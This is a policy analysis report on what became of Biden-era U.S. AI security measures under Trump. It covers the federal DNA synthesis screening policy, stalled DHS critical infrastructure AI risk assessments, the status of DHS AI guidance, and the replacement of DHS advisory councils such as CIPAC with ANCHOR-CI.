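The funding condition is one of the clearest cases of a Biden policy returning under Trump. Hopkins traced it from Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14292 to the AI Action Plan. The data-sharing proposal dealt with a weakness that the Biden framework had not fully addressed. A customer can split a suspicious order among several suppliers, who cannot see one another's orders. Hopkins wanted NIST to appoint a third party to run a shared database, so that suppliers would not have to reveal their customers' business to one another.

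The deadline passed in early August 2025 without a new framework. Almost a year later, the Congressional Research Service still could not determine whether OSTP had finished the revision, Legis1 (2026) reported. Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked OSTP in a letter dated June 24 whether it was considering tighter standards and what extra authority it needed from Congress.

The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, were among those who signed an open letter that month asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Suppliers have a commercial reason to want this, since a company that screens carefully has costs that a careless competitor avoids. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening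 at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum partly to this industry support and partly to rare agreement between the parties on national security. She also lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules, among the risks.

#### The November 2026 policy

The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on November 5, 2026. It was 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security group. Recipients of federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from suppliers on an approved list.

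To get on the list, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with a service that NIST has verified. It must also check who its customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The Department of Health and Human Services will maintain the list with the Agriculture Department, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

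The largest change from 2024 is in how the government checks whether suppliers comply. The older framework relied mainly on suppliers to report their own compliance. Under the new policy, NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and red-team both screening services and suppliers. The red-teaming closely resembles the testing that Executive Order 14110 had assigned to DHS.

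The 2024 framework covered the sale of benchtop machines. The new policy also covers their use in laboratories, and new machines will have to block any job that a verified screening service has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Penalties are also heavier under the new policy. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

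This meets the AI Action Plan's demand for enforcement, at least on paper. The data-sharing recommendation is harder to judge. Screening services will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, which could help investigators connect them, but NTI does not describe a system that compares ordinary-looking orders across suppliers.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language digest of coverage in *Science*, collected reactions from three American researchers. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verified compliance real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy, but found some key terms vague and thought people could still evade it by splitting orders. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it covers new benchtop machines but not existing ones. The policy encourages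 manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in use but does not require them to.

NIST's capacity may prove to be the most immediate problem. The agency has a lot to build in a short time, and the policy makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy doubted that the money was assured. The AI work is also difficult. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST has warned that current screening tools could miss new sequences of concern designed with AI. Suppliers cannot qualify without a verified screening service, so if NIST falls behind, the rest of the system has to wait.

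The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027, about two and a half years after the first start date in the Biden framework. Many suppliers screened orders voluntarily in the meantime, including members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol. But the delay postponed any federal test of how well the screening works.

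The requirement still does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everybody, but those with only privately funded customers have little reason to accept the cost. Executive Order 14292 had told OSTP to develop a strategy for research without federal funding, which the Congressional Research Service observed that earlier policies had not covered. The November policy says only that agencies should implement it in a way that encourages screening of all orders.

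Closing that gap would take a law. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, address it, and NTI wants Congress to merge them into one that covers every supplier, whoever the customer is. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

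## What became of the critical infrastructure assessments and guidance?

The yearly AI risk assessments have stalled. Agencies finished the first round in January 2024, and there is no public confirmation that they finished a second. By July 2026, DHS was telling GAO that sector assessments could not go ahead until the White House completed a wider review of infrastructure policy. DHS's two main guides for infrastructure operators stayed online well after the revocation, although nobody appears to be updating them.

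### The first round and GAO's audit

In December 2024, GAO published its audit of the first round. It checked the nine agencies' 17 assessments against six steps: documenting the method, listing uses of AI, identifying risks, evaluating the level of each risk, identifying ways to reduce risks, and matching those measures to specific risks. The agencies did best at listing uses of AI, which all 17 assessments did, and identifying ways to reduce risks, which 16 did fully. But none fully evaluated the level of risk, which GAO defined as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would cause. Only one addressed likelihood at all, and ten did not match measures to risks. GAO recommended that DHS quickly fix the guidance and template it gave agencies and share the new versions with all of them, and DHS agreed.

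The assessments were less useful because they didn't estimate how likely each risk was. Suppose the agency responsible for water warns that attackers might use AI to write convincing emails to utility staff, or might corrupt an AI system that helps control water treatment. Corrupting the system could do far more harm, but the emails may arrive every week. Without estimating how often each might happen, the agency can't decide which to address first, and CISA can't compare the risks to water with those to energy or dams.

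Agencies told GAO that 90 days had been too short and that they had little data on how their sectors used AI. CISA officials added that there was little history to learn from. These are good reasons for not giving precise probabilities, but less convincing ones for omitting likelihood altogether, since an agency can rank risks roughly and explain its reasoning. GAO also found that DHS's original template had not asked for likelihoods, and most agencies said they had followed it.

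CISA had begun to improve the process before the audit came out. It briefed agencies on the next round in May 2024, held two workshops in July and sent a new template in August. In the template, CISA asked agencies to link remedies to particular uses of AI and to express risks in numbers, such as percentages or rankings. GAO judged that the template still did not fully address likelihood. DHS promised more guidance by March 31, 2025, two months after the second round was due. The second round might well have repeated the main weakness of the first, even if every agency had met its deadline.

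### Did agencies submit the second round?

It is not publicly known whether agencies submitted their assessments. The best evidence that they might have is that they had worked with the new template for about five months by the time Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Some had probably written most of their assessments by then, and an agency could have submitted its assessment early.

On the other hand, the duty ended little more than a week before the deadline. If agencies froze their work at once, as Eric Gastfriend said, work on these assessments would have stopped at the last stage. GAO's latest status note on the recommendation, from July 2026, also does not mention a second round, though DHS had an obvious reason to tell GAO about new assessments, especially if they were better than the old ones.

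That silence is only weak evidence, because the first round was not public either. GAO considered the contents potentially sensitive and did not reveal which agency or sector each finding concerned. DHS could therefore have a complete second round on file without outsiders knowing. A mixture of drafts and a few finished assessments seems more likely, but only DHS or the agencies could confirm it.

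### The pause on National Security Memorandum 22

GAO still lists its recommendation as open. According to GAO's status note, DHS blames this on a pause in carrying out National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), the general federal policy on protecting critical infrastructure.

Biden issued NSM-22 on April 30, 2024, the day after DHS released its AI guidelines. It confirmed the 16 sectors and the lead agency for each, and made CISA the national coordinator. It also required the DHS secretary to send the president a national risk management plan every two years, according to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. The memorandum favored minimum security requirements because the Biden administration thought a purely voluntary approach had limits. The White House also required risk assessments to consider likelihood, so NSM-22 would have pushed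 agencies to add what GAO found missing.

Trump put NSM-22 under review in March 2025 through Executive Order 14239, "Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness". The White House gave the national security adviser 180 days to examine "all critical infrastructure policies" and recommend what to revise, rescind or replace. The aim was to replace an "all-hazards" approach, which prepares for every kind of disaster, with a "risk-informed" one, which concentrates on the risks that matter most. *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts*, a legal commentary on JD Supra, lists NSM-22 among the policies under review and gives the deadline as September 15, 2025. NSM-22 had evidently survived the earlier 45-day review under Executive Order 14148, at least on paper.

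The new review missed its deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reported that the policy documents expected from Executive Order 14239 were still unavailable on March 10, 2026. DHS was still waiting in July, ten months after the deadline.

According to GAO, DHS says sector assessments "cannot be conducted until the review of NSM-22 is completed". Once CISA receives new instructions, it will resume work on assessments with the sector agencies "as appropriate". DHS estimates that it will carry out GAO's recommendation by March 31, 2027, two years after its original target. That date applies to the guidance and template. Agencies would then need time to write the assessments, so a new round is unlikely to be ready until well into 2027, more than three years after the first.

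DHS's explanation is puzzling because Executive Order 14110, not NSM-22, required the AI assessments. DHS could have told GAO that the revocation had made the recommendation irrelevant. The most likely reason it did not is that it now sees AI as one subject within each sector's general risk assessments, which depend on NSM-22. If so, the separate yearly AI assessment is gone, though a broader document may eventually include a passage on AI.

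The pause also leaves some legal duties in place. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 requires sector risk management agencies to assess risks to their sectors, as GAO noted in the audit. The Energy Department, for example, could examine AI risks to the power grid on its own. But the duty GAO describes is general and doesn't include a separate yearly report on AI. Without CISA's template and coordination, each agency would also choose its own method, and nobody would be responsible for spotting a weakness that several sectors share.

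Executive Order 14239 also calls on state and local governments to take more responsibility for preparedness, and DHS directives issued a few days earlier told federal bodies to hand most infrastructure risk management to the states. This may not work for complex technical risks. The Congressional Research Service reports that when DHS asked states to nominate assets for a national list of critical infrastructure, several replied that they lacked the expertise to model what would happen if a complicated system failed. Assessing AI would probably be harder, since one company's product may run in many states and several sectors at once.

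Still, the system was unreliable before the pause. The federal government has struggled with this kind of exercise for two decades. In 2006, DHS's inspector general examined a national database that had grown from 160 assets to 77,069 in three years and found that it listed petting zoos as well as nuclear power plants. Congress then required a more selective list, but in 2022 CISA and other organizations told GAO that the results were of little use. The first AI assessments had a similar problem, because they listed many uses but gave almost no likelihoods, and restoring the deadline alone would not fix that.

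### What the government has issued since June 2026

In June 2026, the White House published its *National Resilience Strategy*, one of the documents that Executive Order 14239 had required 15 months earlier. The strategy calls for simplifying the management of the infrastructure sectors by cutting back redundant advisory bodies, clarifying roles and "revising risk assessment requirements". It also announces a National Risk Register, meant to help set priorities and guide spending.

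The strategy does not name NSM-22 or the AI assessments. It mentions AI twice, both times as something to build or adopt rather than as a danger to infrastructure. The strategy is short and names few specific threats of any kind, so this doesn't show whether the new risk register will include AI. The strategy also cannot have ended the pause by itself, because DHS was still citing the unfinished review in July.

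The White House wants to measure risk through "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios", a standard that could help or hinder future AI assessments. GAO had asked for similar rigor when it told DHS to include likelihood in its assessments. But officials could also use the standard to exclude AI failures that have not happened yet, by arguing that there is no record from which to estimate them. CISA officials had already described the lack of historical data as a problem in 2024.

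Several other documents have followed:

- On July 1, CISA published a notice setting up new councils through which infrastructure companies can advise the government, as CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported. The earlier councils had been a route for discussing AI risks with each sector, so this could make future assessments easier.
- In October, Pogorelec (2026), in *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out*, reported on a CISA strategy that runs to 2030. Its aims are stronger cyber defense, better protection of critical infrastructure and national resilience.
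- On November 2, CISA's acting director sent senior staff a memo on priorities for fiscal 2027. According to Geller (2026), in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*, they include understanding risky dependencies between different kinds of infrastructure and reducing weaknesses that affect whole systems.
- On November 26, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated effort that involves modernizing federal systems.

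The November 2 memo comes closest to the old work. In 2024, CISA read all the sector assessments together to find AI risks that cut across sectors, and a study of dependencies would address similar questions. For example, if a power company and a hospital rely on the same AI service, one failure could affect both. But CISA could study dependencies without considering AI.

None of these documents is known to have replaced NSM-22 or restarted the AI assessments. The situation may have changed between GAO's last update in July and the November 26 announcement more than four months later, but the announcement of a broad effort is not enough to show that it did.

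### The April 2024 guidelines and the November 2024 framework

DHS wrote two general guides for infrastructure under Biden. CISA led the drafting of the April 2024 guidelines, *Mitigating Artificial Intelligence Risk*, and based them partly on the first round of sector assessments. The guidelines divide AI risks into three categories:

- **Attacks using AI**, such as AI-written messages that trick a utility's employees into revealing passwords.
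- **Attacks targeting AI systems**, in which someone manipulates an AI tool that the utility relies on.
- **Failures in AI design and implementation**, in which the tool malfunctions without any attacker.

DHS used the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to manage these risks, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. An operator should "govern" by assigning responsibility for safety and security, "map" where and how it uses AI, "measure" the risks with repeatable methods, and "manage" them by putting controls in place and maintaining them. DHS left the details to each operator because a control that suits a bank may not suit a dam.

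The guidelines also describe AI use in infrastructure at the start of 2024. Agencies had found more than 150 beneficial uses, which CISA sorted into ten types, including forecasting, physical security and customer service. Most systems made predictions rather than generating text or images. Companies mainly used AI for work they had already partly automated, and were slower to adopt it where the results were less certain. DHS acknowledged that generative AI could soon change this, and told GAO it planned to update the guidelines as uses and risks changed.

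The sector assessments were supposed to inform those updates. CISA would collect new assessments each year, look for patterns and revise its advice. With the assessments on hold, the guidelines are still based on what agencies learned in the 90 days after October 30, 2023. The first assessments also didn't estimate how likely each risk was, which probably affected the guidelines, because CISA had little basis for telling operators which risks to deal with first.

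The November 2024 document, the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, divided responsibilities among cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector. DHS and the AI Safety and Security Board divided them this way because a water utility that buys an AI tool, for example, can't inspect how the developer trained it or how well the cloud company protects it. According to Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, the responsibilities included responsible design, control of data, safe deployment and continued monitoring.

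All of this was voluntary. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reported that DHS Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas left it to companies to adopt the framework. FedScoop's *DHS secretary hopes Trump admin will preserve agency’s AI board* reported that he said the board's members had already embraced it and that he had talked to individual companies about putting it into practice. Several board members ran major AI companies, so their support had some value. But there is no known public count of the companies that changed their practices, so it is hard to say how much practical effect the framework had before or after the revocation.

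The framework did not fix the problems with the assessments either. CISA officials told GAO that the framework covered the level of impact but not the likelihood of an event.

### Did DHS remove its AI guidance?

There is no evidence that DHS or CISA deleted any of the five documents in the table below, though for two of them the evidence is too thin to give a current status. The table uses four categories. A document is *withdrawn* if the agency took it down or declared that it no longer applies, and *archived* if the agency keeps it available but labels it as old. It is *online but no longer maintained* if it is still available without such a label but nobody is known to be updating it, and *replaced* if the agency has issued a successor.

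| Document | Status | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 guidelines for infrastructure operators | Online but no longer maintained | Third-party copy of the CISA page, March 15, 2026 |
| November 2024 framework of roles and responsibilities | Online but no longer maintained | On a CISA list of publications, September 2025 |
| 2024 report on AI and CBRN threats | Not established | Missing from the same CISA list, September 2025 |
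| CISA's AI roadmap for 2023–2024 | Archived | "Archive" mark on a PDF filed under April 2025; archive banner on the web page, June 2025 |
| CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, January 2025 | Not established after its release | On a CISA list of publications, January 2025 |

The CISA page for the April 2024 guidelines loaded normally almost 14 months after the revocation, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, a reference site that saves the pages it cites. A banner on the page said that CISA was not actively managing its website because of a lapse in federal funding. The banner applied to the whole site, so it does not suggest that anyone had made a decision about the guidelines. The better reason to call them unmaintained is that DHS planned updates and is not known to have issued any.

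The evidence for the November 2024 framework is older and less direct. In September 2025, CISA's *Partner AI Publications* still listed the framework first among DHS publications and described it as "groundbreaking guidance". The same page also listed Biden's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked eight months earlier. These listings make a thorough purge of Biden-era AI material unlikely, but they also suggest that nobody was checking the page very carefully. A listing can also stay up after the file it links to is removed.

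CISA's *Roadmap for AI* is the only one of the five with a clear official label. CISA listed it as a key publication in January 2025, but by June it carried a banner warning that archived material "may not reflect current policy or programs". The PDF that CISA (2025) filed under April is marked "archive", so CISA probably archived the roadmap in the spring.

CISA archived the roadmap during the review under Executive Order 14179, but this doesn't prove that the reviewers ordered it. The roadmap was a plan for 2023 and 2024, which had passed, so an agency trying to keep its website current might have archived it under any president. CISA was also inconsistent, since in June 2025 it still had a page of frequently asked questions about the roadmap that called Executive Order 14110 "landmark".

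The CBRN report is harder to trace. Its absence from the September 2025 list is only weak evidence that it was withdrawn, because CISA described the list as a selection of key publications and may never have included the report. If the report's web page has moved or disappeared, the breakup of CWMD could be the reason. No known public notice withdraws the report or its findings.

The playbook came out in the last weeks of the Biden administration. It explains how AI developers, providers and users can voluntarily share information about AI-related security problems with CISA and its partners. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 included new proposals on incident response, but these did not by themselves replace the playbook. Companies could have kept using it whatever happened to its web page, as long as CISA still had staff to receive their reports.

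CISA also kept some of its more technical advice online. In September 2025, its main AI page still included a recommendation that manufacturers build security into AI systems from the start, and a link to a guide on AI threats that CISA had produced with Australia's cyber agency. This material is useful against attacks on AI systems but less helpful to a utility worried that an AI tool will make a bad decision, one of the three risks in the April 2024 guidelines.

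An old guide without a label may cause operators more trouble than an archived one. The roadmap has a banner saying it is out of date. The April 2024 guidelines had no such label, so someone who found them in 2026 would have had to work out that Trump had revoked the order behind them and that they described AI use at the beginning of 2024. The advice to assign responsibility, keep track of AI tools and test them is still sound. The descriptions of what those tools do and what attackers can do with AI most need revision.

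The status of three other DHS products is also unclear: the initial framework for testing DNA screening, the report on the software pilot, and the plan for promoting the guidelines abroad. DHS may never have published some of them in full, so their absence from its website does not necessarily mean that anyone removed them.

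## Which advisory bodies were disbanded, and what replaced them?

DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees on January 20, 2025, and abolished eight of the committees less than seven weeks later. The AI Safety and Security Board was one of the eight, and it has no direct successor. Abolishing the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), another of the eight, disrupted routine work more, because CIPAC had allowed companies and agencies to privately prepare joint advice on threats. DHS replaced CIPAC on July 1, 2026, after a gap of almost 16 months.

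### The January memo and the March notice

On the day Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, acting DHS Secretary Benjamine Huffman signed a memo ending all current memberships on DHS advisory committees, though the committees continued to exist. According to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*, Huffman told the dismissed members that they could reapply. He also wrote that future committee work would focus "solely on advancing our critical mission to protect the homeland". At that point, it was reasonable to expect the AI board to return with new members.

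On February 19, Trump signed Executive Order 14217, "Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy". It gave three of his senior advisers 30 days to suggest more advisory committees for closure. DHS acted before the 30 days were up. In the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), which appeared on March 13, it abolished eight committees with effect from March 7. Besides the AI board and CIPAC, they were:

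- the Homeland Security Academic Partnership Council
- the Tribal Homeland Security Advisory Council
- the Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program
- the Homeland Security Science and Technology Advisory Committee
- the Cyber Investigations Advisory Board
- the Data Privacy and Integrity Advisory Committee

The word "discretionary" in the notice's title helps explain which committees DHS closed. In January, Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, had sent DHS a list of 35 advisory committees and the legal basis for each. He marked 20 as created by Congress, and none of them was among the eight closed in March. The law requires CISA's Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, for example, so DHS did not close it, although its members had lost their posts in January. Peters listed Executive Order 14110 as the AI board's legal basis.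 That order had been revoked by March, so it no longer required DHS to keep the board, which by then had no members.

DHS gave general reasons for both decisions. Huffman cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", and a spokesperson told The Record that the department would not tolerate committees whose agendas undermined its national security mission or the president's program. In the March notice, DHS wrote only that closing the eight bodies was in its best interest. None of these explanations addressed the AI board specifically.

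Peters accepted that every president has a right to choose advisers, but he called it "brash and shortsighted" for DHS to dismiss the old ones without qualified replacements ready, and he warned of delays to legally required work. Brian Harrell, a former DHS assistant secretary, defended the dismissals, telling The Record that most committees are political and that the administration needed "ideological synergies" to reduce risks quickly. His argument supports appointing new members, but it doesn't explain why DHS later abolished committees it could have filled with its own choices.

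### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The clearest immediate damage was to the Cyber Safety Review Board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a campaign in which hackers linked to China broke into the networks of at least nine telecommunications companies. The board brought together officials and private experts to study major cyber incidents. The investigation was unrelated to AI and was still underway when Huffman dismissed the board's members.

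One dismissed member told Axios that the review was still in its early stages (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*). Katie Moussouris, who had left the board the previous spring, expected that any new members would have to start again. She said they would have notes from the interviews but would miss much of the context because they had not been in the room.

Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, accused Trump of trying to "stack the CSRB with loyalists" and feared a delay. The committee's Republican chairman, Mark Green, replied that the new DHS leadership should be free to decide the board's future, including whether it was the best way to examine intrusions. Green had a point about who should sit on the board, but DHS could have made that decision after the review or appointed successors immediately.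 The March notice did not abolish the board, but the board could not continue its investigation without members.

Mark Montgomery, a former director of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to study cyber defense, said losing the review board's private-sector experts could have an "operational impact". He considered this loss more serious than the disruption to CISA's general advisory committee. The AI board only gave advice, so by that measure closing it was a smaller loss.

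### The AI Safety and Security Board

The board's 22 original members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, and executives from Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the defense company Northrop Grumman. Other members included Maryland's governor, Seattle's mayor, the director of OSTP, leaders of civil rights groups and a representative of Stanford HAI. DHS planned quarterly meetings starting in May 2024, so the board would have met about three times before the change of president. Its main product was the November 2024 framework of roles and responsibilities.

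Critics objected that companies selling AI had too much influence over the board's advice on its dangers. DHS Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas had deliberately left out social media companies. This excluded Meta, then the leading American developer of open-weight models, although the board's advice covered how developers should behave.

The complaint about company influence is partly fair, because the companies covered by the framework helped decide its recommendations for them. But the board could only advise, so a board of only independent academics could not have imposed requirements either. Including the chief executives also had a practical advantage because they could change their own companies' practices without waiting for a regulator.

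Abolishing the board removed little that was already working. It had no inspectors, no power over companies and no known investigation in progress. Its framework outlasted it, and AI companies had other ways to talk to the government.

The larger loss was the work the board might have done next. Nobody else was responsible for revising the framework as AI changed, or for asking whether companies were following it. The board was also unusual in bringing together an AI developer, an airline, a governor and a civil rights lawyer to discuss the same system. An airline executive could explain what happens when a software supplier fails, and the developer would have to consider that alongside its own tests. It is hard to say whether four meetings a year would have produced much of this.

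The White House has since rebuilt part of this connection. In July 2026, it announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software weaknesses found by advanced AI and coordinate their responses, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group's job is more urgent than the board's but narrower, because a flaw that AI finds in a hospital's software is a different problem from an AI tool that gives the hospital bad advice.

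DHS's role in the new arrangements is less certain. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that CISA was missing from public discussions of the White House's AI task force. Experts told him that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. The old board had reported to the DHS secretary, so DHS was automatically involved.

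### Why CIPAC mattered more

When DHS established CIPAC in March 2006, it exempted the council from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, using a power that section 871 of the Homeland Security Act gives the DHS secretary. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires an agency seeking collective advice from a group that includes outsiders to announce the meeting in advance, let the public attend and provide access to the materials. These rules keep lobbying visible, but a public meeting is a poor place to discuss how someone might disable a power station.

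Suppose the Energy Department wanted electricity companies to agree on how to limit an AI tool that helps balance the grid. To give useful advice, the companies would have to describe where they use the tool and what would happen if it failed. Under CIPAC, they could discuss this in private and give the department one joint recommendation. Without CIPAC's exemption, the meeting would normally have to be public.

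Companies in each infrastructure sector formed a coordinating council, and the relevant government agencies formed a matching one. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022), the industry councils organized and governed themselves, though the lead agency had to confirm each year that a council's membership was balanced. CISA and the agencies worked to ensure that enough members had security clearances to receive classified warnings.

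The privacy of CIPAC meetings had limits. According to CISA (2024), one of its officials attended every meeting to check compliance, and the agency normally posted a general agenda online. The public could still request records under the Freedom of Information Act, although exemptions for trade secrets and other sensitive material might apply. Participants could not make federal policy, and CISA warned that closed meetings were not necessarily the right place to discuss future regulations.

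An agency could brief companies about a threat without CIPAC, because a briefing does not produce collective advice. DHS therefore did not outlaw information sharing when it abolished CIPAC. But in a working meeting, a briefing can easily turn into a discussion of what the government should do, and participants would then have needed CIPAC's exemption.

### The 16 months without a replacement

DHS had renewed CIPAC's charter for two years on September 9, 2024, according to an official notice distributed by The eRulemaking Program. DHS closed the council with 18 months of that term left. The effect of Huffman's January memo on CIPAC is less clear, because its members were organizations rather than individual advisers. Accounts generally date the start of the disruption to March.

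Infrastructure companies soon found it harder to work with federal agencies. Smart Cities Dive reported that several industry representatives said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government. The oil and natural gas sector stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings until DHS restored legal protections, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute.

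Some channels survived, including CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and centers run by the Energy Department and the National Security Agency. But in the CyberScoop opinion article *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official argued that none of them replaced the sector councils as a steady forum for government and industry.

There is no public count of the AI discussions that companies canceled or never started. But it was a bad time for DHS to remove the usual way of consulting operators as a group, because the yearly AI risk assessments had stalled and agencies had complained in 2024 that they lacked data on how their sectors used AI. Operators were the obvious people to ask for that data.

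DHS offered little explanation beyond saying that CIPAC was not flexible enough for modern threats. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, later told Cybersecurity Dive that when CIPAC began, it "never made any explicit focus on cybersecurity." That may be true of the 2006 version, but the 2022 charter repeatedly addressed cybersecurity. It also let a lead agency quickly form a temporary group on an urgent threat, and let CISA set up groups covering several sectors. CISA could have used either power for AI.

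The former CISA official made better criticisms of CIPAC, writing that membership could stagnate, that the quality of advice varied and that some sectors' rules kept newcomers out. In 2022, CISA's industry advisers had also noted that some sectors were much better able than others to support national work on risk. These problems justified reforming CIPAC, but not closing it more than a year before a replacement was ready.

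DHS confirmed in January 2026 that it was working on a replacement council. The following month, several sector representatives said they had received little or no concrete information about it, although one official said DHS had briefed all the sector councils (FDD, 2026). Leadership turmoil at DHS then delayed approval. A source told CyberScoop that Markwayne Mullin, who replaced Kristi Noem as secretary, sympathized with operators who felt abandoned and wanted to repair the relationship (*DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*).

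### ANCHOR-CI

DHS replaced CIPAC with the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), which it established through a Federal Register notice on July 1, 2026. ANCHOR-CI has the same legal basis as CIPAC, but CISA has much more control over who takes part.

| | CIPAC | ANCHOR-CI |
|---|---|---|
| Established | March 2006 | July 1, 2026 |
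| Legal basis | Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act | The same |
| Exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act | Yes | Yes |
| Types of council | Sector and cross-sector | Sector, cross-sector, industry and regional |
| Choice of industry members | Self-governing sector councils | CISA approves or appoints members; lead agencies can recommend them |
| Term | Two years at its last renewal | Two years, renewable |

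CIPAC had the same exemption from transparency rules as its replacement, although CyberScoop described the exemption as a key difference between the two. Some industry representatives worried about the replacement's two-year term, but DHS had last renewed CIPAC for two years as well.

A more serious disagreement concerns legal protection. Smart Cities Dive reported that ANCHOR-CI lacks CIPAC's liability protections, while FDD wrote that it preserves CIPAC's legal protections. Errol Weiss, security chief at the health sector's information sharing center, told Smart Cities Dive that companies had relied on those protections when they discussed sensitive weaknesses.

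CISA's account of CIPAC supports FDD's reading, since it includes closed meetings and exemption from the advisory committee law but no protection from lawsuits or regulators. Some of the confusion may come from a separate 2015 law, which protects companies that share cyber threat information and lapsed temporarily in September 2025. Weiss's concern still has a practical basis, because a company may hesitate to admit a serious weakness in front of a government agency even when the public and the press are kept out.

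Because CISA controls membership, it could bring in a cloud provider or a small rural utility that the old sector councils had overlooked, and assemble a group quickly after an attack. But companies may speak less freely in a council whose members serve with the CISA director's approval. Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official, noted in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that the founding notice left out many of the procedures in CIPAC's charter, including detailed rules on ethics, meetings and records. She expected these to appear later in bylaws. Murray now runs a nonprofit that coordinates between sectors and hopes to contribute to the new system, so she has an interest in how CISA fills in the details.

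The regional councils have also made some companies uneasy. DHS argued in its notice that states and localities are best placed to manage security and resilience, but operators told Smart Cities Dive that local governments are not ready to deal with sophisticated hackers. A regional council makes sense for hurricanes or wildfires, but an AI service may fail in every region on the same day.

### Does ANCHOR-CI cover AI?

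ANCHOR-CI's remit is broad enough to cover AI. DHS gave the cross-sector councils responsibility for "current and emerging threats, interdependencies, or other issues" that affect more than one sector or industry. The former CISA official writing in CyberScoop offered a council on AI threats as his own example of what CISA might do. Murray also counted AI among the problems that cross sector boundaries.

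The industry councils could also be useful. Data center operators and cloud companies serve many sectors without fitting neatly into any one, and much of the AI that infrastructure operators buy depends on both. Bob Kolasky, a former director of CISA's National Risk Management Center, told CyberScoop that he expected the government to eventually designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as critical infrastructure. That would give them a clearer place in the system.

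An AI council could supply some of the information missing from the first sector assessments, such as which tools operators use and how often those tools fail, but it would not require any agency to write a new assessment. It would also be unlikely to recreate the AI Safety and Security Board, because ANCHOR-CI is for infrastructure operators, government bodies and organizations with direct security responsibilities. The civil rights groups that sat on the board do not obviously fit any of these categories.

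CISA was still setting up the new structure in September 2026 (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). Kolasky considered it an open question whether ANCHOR-CI would improve on what the administration had scrapped. There is no public sign yet of a council devoted to AI.

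## What did the AI Action Plan bring back, and was its information-sharing center built?

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 brought back parts of DHS's AI work, mostly in a changed form and without deadlines. Its most prominent assignment for DHS was the AI-ISAC, a center through which companies and agencies would warn one another about AI security threats. In February 2026, officials were still working on a memo about how to set it up, and it is not known to have launched since. In July 2026, the government opened a related clearinghouse for software flaws that AI discovers, but it put the Treasury in charge.

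### A plan without deadlines

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, a day after the 180-day deadline in Executive Order 14179. Its 28 pages include sections on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The three officials who signed its introduction held the posts that Trump had assigned to review Biden's AI policies. They wrote that their objective was to "articulate policy recommendations", according to an unofficial copy that Chiang posted online. *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, describes the contents as "nonbinding policy goals".

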